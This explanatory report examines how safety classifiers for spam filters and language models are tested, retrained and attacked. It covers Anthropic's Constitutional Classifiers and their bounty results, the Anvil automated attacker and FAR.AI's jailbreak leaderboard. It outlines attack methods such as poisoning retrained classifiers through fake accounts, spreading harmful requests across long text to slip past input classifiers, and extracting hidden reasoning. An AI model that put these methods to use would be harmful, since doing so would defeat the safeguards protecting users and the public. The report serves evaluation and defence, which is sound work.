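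Wrong labels can also come from public data. Chang and colleagues give two examples of harmless prompts that their system blocked, a request for a coding exercise and one for a day's sightseeing in Rome. Each matched an entry in a public collection of jailbreak prompts. In the printed excerpts, one entry asks for a coding tutor and the other for a travel plan, and neither asks for anything harmful. The researchers attribute the blocks to cautious matching, but the simpler explanation may be that some entries in the collection aren't jailbreaks.

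In Sangfor's system, people confirm each new threat, and a language model then checks the label of each generated example against a description of that threat. Half of the examples are harmless, to protect legitimate users. When the threat is a new subject, such as gambling, all the harmless examples are also about that subject; for gambling, they include advice against it. Otherwise, the classifier could do well in training by blocking every message that mentions gambling.

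### Forgetting older attacks

Retraining a classifier on new attacks can make it worse at what it had already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A spam filter retrained only on PDF spam might again miss spam with misspelled words. Designers can reduce the risk by mixing older examples into the training data or by changing only a small part of the model.

Yang and colleagues compared two ways of updating their classifier. Its F1 score on ordinary prompts was 85% after they trained a small set of added parameters and left the rest unchanged, and 80% after they changed all the parameters. F1 combines the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe prompts that the classifier flags. Because 640 of the 954 ordinary prompts were unsafe, the score can be high even if the classifier blocks many prompts from legitimate users. If the researchers calculated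 F1 for the unsafe class, as is usual, a filter that blocked every prompt would also score 80%.

In most of their experiments, Yang and colleagues reset the classifier before each new jailbreak method, so it had no earlier methods to forget. They also updated one classifier on all ten methods in turn, and it detected every test prompt. But they describe testing it on each method just after it learned that method, which doesn't show whether it still recognised the first method after learning the tenth. To find out, a designer has to repeat the tests for all earlier attacks after every update.

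### Poisoning through retraining

Attackers can pose as users to feed bad data to a classifier that learns from its users. In the simulated attack on an intrusion detector, planting about 1% of the training data was enough to ruin one version. Retraining a classifier while it is in use gives attackers repeated chances to plant such data.

Attackers can push the classifier in either direction. Spammers who open accounts with an email provider can mark their own messages as legitimate, so that the retrained filter lets similar ones through. Attackers can also make legitimate inputs look malicious. With a system like that of Chang and colleagues, someone could send jailbreaks worded like a bank's ordinary customer queries. Any that the second check caught would enter the collection, and real customers' queries might start to match them. The system also gathers public data sets and ranks them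 by likes and downloads, which an attacker could inflate. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may try to manipulate the system, but they didn't test whether an attacker could corrupt its collection.

Human review makes poisoning harder but doesn't rule it out. An attacker could flood the reviewers with strange but harmless conversations to delay their review of the dangerous ones. A designer can also limit how many training examples any one account contributes. Each retrained classifier can then be compared with the previous version on a trusted set of inputs that never includes user submissions. If the new version does worse, the designer can go back to the old one. This comparison won't reveal damage that affects only inputs unlike those in the trusted set, so the designer has to watch for complaints after each update.

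### Rehearsing the repair

Sangfor's staff already use attacks found in internal tests for retraining, and Peng and colleagues suggest bug bounties as another source. The labels are reliable because the testers know which inputs they wrote. The usefulness of the examples depends on how well the testers guess what real attackers will do, but judging by the imitation method, the designer may need very few examples.

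A test can also measure how long detection and repair take. In a covert test of a spam filter, the testers could start sending a new kind of disguised email on Monday. If the staff notice on Thursday and install a repaired filter the following Tuesday, the organisation learns that it takes three days to detect such an attack and five to repair the filter. It may also find that most of the five days went on labelling emails, in which case faster retraining would hardly help.

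The retest should include an adaptive attack and some methods that the testers kept back, as well as fresh emails. Automated tests can't fully replace human testers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on safeguard classifiers for language models, warns that relying only on synthetic tests may produce a classifier that fits a limited set of test cases, and recommends regular attacks by human testers. It also reports that faults in the surrounding software could create effective jailbreaks. The testers should therefore attack the whole updated system, since even a well-trained classifier can't stop messages that skip it because of a configuration error.

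## Testing the safety classifiers of large language models

A company that runs a language model can put safeguard classifiers at several points. An input classifier checks the user's prompt before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer as the model writes it, and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. A probe is a much smaller classifier that uses the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. Because these are already computed, a probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token (a word or part of a word), compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

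Developers also train the language model itself to refuse dangerous requests. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured what each layer adds, using a sample of prompts that testers had written to break the system. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of them. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, adding an input classifier lowered it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well lowered it to 0.5%. The unprotected model's rate is low, probably because testers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the safeguards.

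A check can also run after the answer is finished. Since June 2026, Claude has assessed many of its own conversations for signs of harmful activity, according to BusinessToday's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. On Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flags 78% of the conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, with a reported false positive rate of 1%. The 78% doesn't account for harmful conversations that the more expensive classifier missed. A false positive doesn't stop anyone's work, because the self-assessment only marks conversations for later review.

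### What counts as a failure

Unlike a spam email, which either reaches the inbox or doesn't, a language model's answer to a dangerous question can be vague, wrong or partial, so testers need a rule for when an answer counts as a failure of the safeguards. Sharma and colleagues had a model without safeguards answer each test question and turned its answers into a list of key facts. A language model then graded the guarded model's answers against the list. An answer counted as a failure if it scored at least half the average score of the unguarded model's answers.

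They also argue that a universal jailbreak matters more than one harmful answer. Someone without expertise who wants to build a weapon must complete many steps and can't check the answers, so they need detailed and reliable help with most of the steps. Suppose a process has ten steps and a jailbreak gets a useful answer for each with a probability of 60%. If the steps are independent, the chance of useful answers to all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Real steps aren't independent, and a person who already knows some of them needs less help, so the calculation only shows why a jailbreak that works on every question is much worse than one that works on six in ten.

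As with a spam filter, the share of harmful inputs caught means little without the false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate requests refused. In November 2026, Anthropic recommended measuring both a model's compliance with harmful requests and its refusal of harmless ones, as Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A Scale Labs leaderboard already scores each model separately on potentially harmful answers and refusals of benign requests, but it ranks models by the first score.

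A classifier with a low average refusal rate can still refuse a few people often. Suppose one conversation in 200 is about chemistry, and a classifier wrongly blocks 5% of those and nothing else. Its refusal rate over all traffic is only 0.025%, but a chemistry teacher would be wrongly refused every few days. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers increased refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry than for ordinary traffic.

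### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The constitution in the name is a list of rules, in ordinary language, on what users may and may not ask for. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explaining high-school chemistry and forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A language model writes example prompts and answers for each rule, and software then translates, rewords and disguises them to make the training data more varied. The designers also have a language model invent new attacks to add to the training data. This is proactive defence because it all happens before any real attacker has seen the classifier. The designers can also change the rules to train a new version for a different danger.

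#### The prototype and its testers

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype through a bug bounty. They chose 405 people from 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. The testers knew how the system was built and had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A report could earn up to $15,000, and the programme paid $95,000 in total.

The researchers estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours testing, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They calculated this figure from usage logs and then adjusted it to match the hours that testers reported. The researchers acknowledge that this adjustment may make the estimate too high.

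None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required the same level of detail, no report had more than five sufficient answers, and no tester had more than six across all their reports. Staff traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The most successful reports mostly exploited the grading, for example with long answers that earned points but would have been of little use.

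This was a strong result, but the prototype could not have been sold because it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The researchers then built a more practical version with smaller classifiers, new thresholds and a constitution limited to chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it refused about 19 more (0.38 percentage points) than the model did without classifiers. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked over 95% of a set of jailbreak attempts assembled by software, compared with 14% for the model alone.

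No bounty hunters attacked this second version for the paper. Sharma and colleagues therefore showed that one version could withstand thousands of hours of human attacks and that another used little enough compute and refused few enough harmless requests to be practical, but not that one system could do both.

#### Weaknesses and redesign

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports two weaknesses found in further tests of this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request across a longer text so that the input classifier didn't detect it. They could also get the model to give answers that looked harmless to an output classifier, which checked the answer without the question. These attacks made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference between the two suggests that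 attackers could find others that reduce the model's accuracy less.

The designers replaced the pair of classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question but uses about 50% more compute. To reduce this, they added a lightweight classifier that checks exchanges first and passes only suspicious ones to the better classifier. In the final version, a probe does the first check and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then combines both scores.

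Testers tried to get eight questions answered under each design. In the table, a serious jailbreak is one that got answers to more than five of them, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Attempts by testers | Serious jailbreaks | Share of real traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
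| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The large drop in computation is easy to verify from the design, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the testers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final design were as easy to break as the oldest one, there would still be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 serious jailbreaks would occur in its share of the attempts. For the exchange classifier, the corresponding chance of at most two is about 25%. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which they aren't, so the true uncertainty is greater. The designs also guarded different language models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments between rounds.

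Still, the final design also did better than the oldest by other measures. Against the oldest design, four jailbreaks got the model to answer all eight questions at half the detail, after an average of 27 hours' work each. Nobody found such a jailbreak against the final design in about 1,736 hours of work.

The paper compares its final refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%, but its own version of the oldest design refused only 0.073% of traffic. From that baseline, refusals fell by about a third. The two intermediate designs refused less than the final one. These rates also count correct refusals of harmful requests. In a separate comparison, the probe flagged more benign scientific questions than the ordinary classifiers did, so scientists may notice a difference that the overall rate doesn't show.

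A footnote in the paper gives another reason for caution. Bounty testers made 569,000 attempts against the two-stage classifier and found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Expert testers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Who does the testing

How well a safeguard does in testing depends on who attacks it. Developers rely on their own staff, invited experts and government institutes, paid contests open to the public, and increasingly automated attackers.

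Staff can test a classifier while it is still in development and change it the same day. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* notes that much of the testing of language models still takes place inside the companies that develop them. Employees have the most access, but they have the same conflict of interest as the designers and may have the same blind spots.

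The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), government testers with no product to sell, examined several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, including early ones that the public never used. Anthropic reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that the testers found a range of vulnerabilities before and after deployment, and that its engineers used the findings to improve the system. This account comes from Anthropic, which decides what findings to publish.

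Public contests attract people whom a company would not think to hire. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the best performer in the original Arena, Gray Swan's contest platform, was a lawyer from Melbourne. When the Arena opened in September 2024, contestants could jailbreak the weakest models within minutes and usually broke even the best-defended ones within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that models have since become substantially more robust and that fewer people now have both the skill and the patience to attack them. The company's community has about 15,000 members, but he says keeping them interested takes a lot of work.

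In October 2026, Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes from sponsors including Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The contest tests whether planted text can take control of an agent, so its results will provide little evidence about classifiers that screen for questions about weapons. For more sensitive work, Gray Swan runs private contests in which vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards.

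### Anvil, an automated tester

Human testers have begun to run out of time before they find serious flaws. In one bounty on Anthropic's biological classifiers, they spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions, and weaker ones for three others. These figures come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anvil, an automated tester Anthropic presented in November.

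Anvil runs many separate copies of Claude at once. Each one attacks a guarded model, reads the reply and adjusts its next message, which makes Anvil an adaptive attacker. Staff can also give it strategies to start from. Across the 24 combinations of the same eight biological questions and three generations of classifiers, it found a more severe jailbreak than the human testers in 23 and an equally severe one in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours to find jailbreaks that gave significant harmful information. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* had reported the same result in October and added that it let the company bring forward a goal planned for January 2027.

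Human testers still found strategies that Anvil missed. Claude sorted samples of both sides' attacks into 54 strategies. Both sides had used 30 of these, only the human testers had used 18, and only Anvil had used six. The strategies that only Anvil had used were more effective, with a median score of 0.65, compared with 0.38 for those that only the human testers had used. But a designer who replaced the human testers with Anvil would have missed a third of the known strategies.

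The comparison may also favour Anvil because of its tools. Anvil broke 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's previous automated tester broke 75 on a similar budget. One of Anvil's advantages over the older system was a tool for probing the classifiers' scores, whereas an outside attacker usually sees only whether the model answered. Anthropic produced all of these results itself, using its own tester on its own classifiers.

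#### Disqualified successes

For cybersecurity, the guarded model had to carry out a whole simulated attack without setting off the classifiers. Outside experts tried 22 combinations of task and model and reported success on 11. Anthropic disqualified nine of these because the experts had used another model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run some of the code. Anvil succeeded on all 24 combinations it was tested on under this strict rule, and its first success on each took between half an hour and three and a half hours.

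The strict rule measures what the guarded model contributes by itself, which its designer needs to know, but a real criminal has no reason to follow the rule. The nine disqualified attacks show what someone with several models can do, so they should count when the threat model includes such a person.

Anthropic also found that the safeguards raised the number of messages Anvil needed for most tasks from 100–1,000 to 1,000–10,000, and increased the cost of an attack by as much as 28 times. An automated attacker can still send that many messages in an afternoon. A company that watches for unusual accounts might stop an outsider long before then, though the test didn't measure that.

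#### Measuring an update

Designers can run the same automated attack again after each update, which is hard to do with people. Anthropic did this with classifiers that stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning, the working notes that the model writes before it answers. Anvil first found a serious leak after 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200. Anthropic then updated the classifiers several times and measured them in three ways:

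- When staff replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that got through fell from 31.5% to 0.4%.
- When Anvil could adapt its attacks, the number of requests it needed to succeed in half of its sessions rose from 2,631 to 9,003 on Claude Opus 5.5, and from 1,254 to 3,764 on Claude Fable 5.1.
- In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Claude Opus 5, and from 33.8% to zero on Claude Fable 5.1.

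Judged by the fixed attacks, the update appears to be an almost complete repair, but it made success about three times as expensive for an attacker who adapts. The two measures use different units, but a designer who saw only the first would have greatly overestimated the improvement. The fall in real attacks is the most encouraging result, although Anthropic made other improvements at the same time and doesn't attribute the whole fall to the work with Anvil.

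An automated attacker could be as useful to criminals as to designers. Anvil uses a Claude model to attack, and when Anthropic switched on that model's safeguards, they blocked 97% of the sessions, most of them at the first request. That makes it harder to build a copy of Anvil on Claude, but not on a model with weaker safeguards.

### What it costs to break a model

Each developer has tested its own safeguards in its own way, so the results are hard to compare. In July 2026, the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on models from four developers (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). The researchers collected 67 building blocks of jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500.

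The test used 360 harmful requests, split evenly among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. The researchers ran an attack on the full set only if it first passed trials on a few requests. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
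|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain. Under the report's definition, a universal jailbreak need only work in one domain, and most of those found by the random search worked in just one.

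The cost estimate depends mainly on the price of an attempt and the share of attempts that succeed:

expected cost = cost per attempt / success rate

If an attempt costs $5 and one in 50 produces a universal jailbreak, finding one costs $250 on average. Timm and colleagues also correct for jailbreaks that largely duplicate each other. When no attempt succeeds, testers can't calculate this average, but they can calculate a lower bound on it. After 1,000 failures, the success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, so at $5 per attempt an attacker should expect to spend at least about $1,700. The $14,200 figure is also a statistical lower bound, based on the researchers' own costs, and it applies only if a universal jailbreak exists among the combinations they drew from.

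#### A floor on the test

The bound holds for an attacker who uses FAR.AI's toolkit and picks combinations at random. Someone with a better method might pay far less. Method made a large difference on the two weaker models. On Grok, 6.3% of the random attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the shares were 1.8% and 46%. The dollar figures cover what the attacker pays the developer for access to the model, but not the work of building the toolkit, which FAR.AI had already done.

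The researchers also excluded every attack that adapts to the model's replies, because running such searches for so many combinations would have cost too much. They say these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, said on the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible one. Anvil does adapt to the model's replies, so its success against Anthropic's classifiers does not contradict the zeros for Claude in the table.

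A model that fails this test has a weakness that other developers have already learned to prevent. Stronger attacks may still succeed against a model that passes, so FAR.AI presents the leaderboard as a minimum standard and doesn't certify any model as secure. The ranking depends only on the number and cost of universal jailbreaks, so a developer could improve its position by making its model refuse more legitimate questions.

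#### Errors in the grading

Three automated graders classified each answer as harmful or harmless. The researchers compared the graders' labels with human judgements of 600 answers. The graders misclassified 2.3% of the harmless answers as successful jailbreaks, so the high counts for Grok and Gemini are unlikely to be false alarms. But they missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology.

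Such misses matter because an attack must score above 75% to count as universal. If the graders missed a third of the successes of every biological attack, an attack that always worked would score only about 67%. The graders probably miss fewer of the clearest successes, and they did find ten universal biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.3, an earlier version. Still, the report's finding that Grok 4.5 had none in biology is weaker evidence of improvement than it appears. In the other four domains, the expert found about as many universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

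#### Reactions and later rankings

FAR.AI sent the developers of the affected models full transcripts of successful attacks and removed the dangerous details from the public report. It plans to update the ranking as new models appear. A separate leaderboard by the security company F5 gives some support to the top and bottom of the ranking. *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026), the leaderboard's August edition, reports that Claude Fable 5 entered at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, so the result for Anthropic and OpenAI doesn't depend on a single model from each.

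*Constitutional Classifiers++* thanks FAR.AI for attacking various versions of its safeguards, so Anthropic may already have repaired some weaknesses that FAR.AI's testers knew how to find. In that case, the zeros would partly show that earlier testing worked, but they would be a less independent measure of how well the safeguards resist unfamiliar attackers.

### Standards and legal duties

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare across models, or how much stronger they should become as models become more capable. The tests described here support this finding, because a safeguard could pass any one of them and fail the others. Anthropic's bounty required answers to every question at half the detail of an unguarded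 model, FAR.AI required success on three-quarters of the requests in one domain, and Anthropic's cybersecurity test disqualified attackers who had help from another model.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is one attempt at a common rule. To meet it, a developer's safeguards must withstand a published set of attack types for which others already have working defences. The standard is voluntary for now, but FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems.

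The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it sets no number of hours, success rate or list of attacks that a safeguard must withstand. A developer can say it has done adversarial testing whether it replays a thousand old jailbreaks or runs an adaptive attacker for two days.
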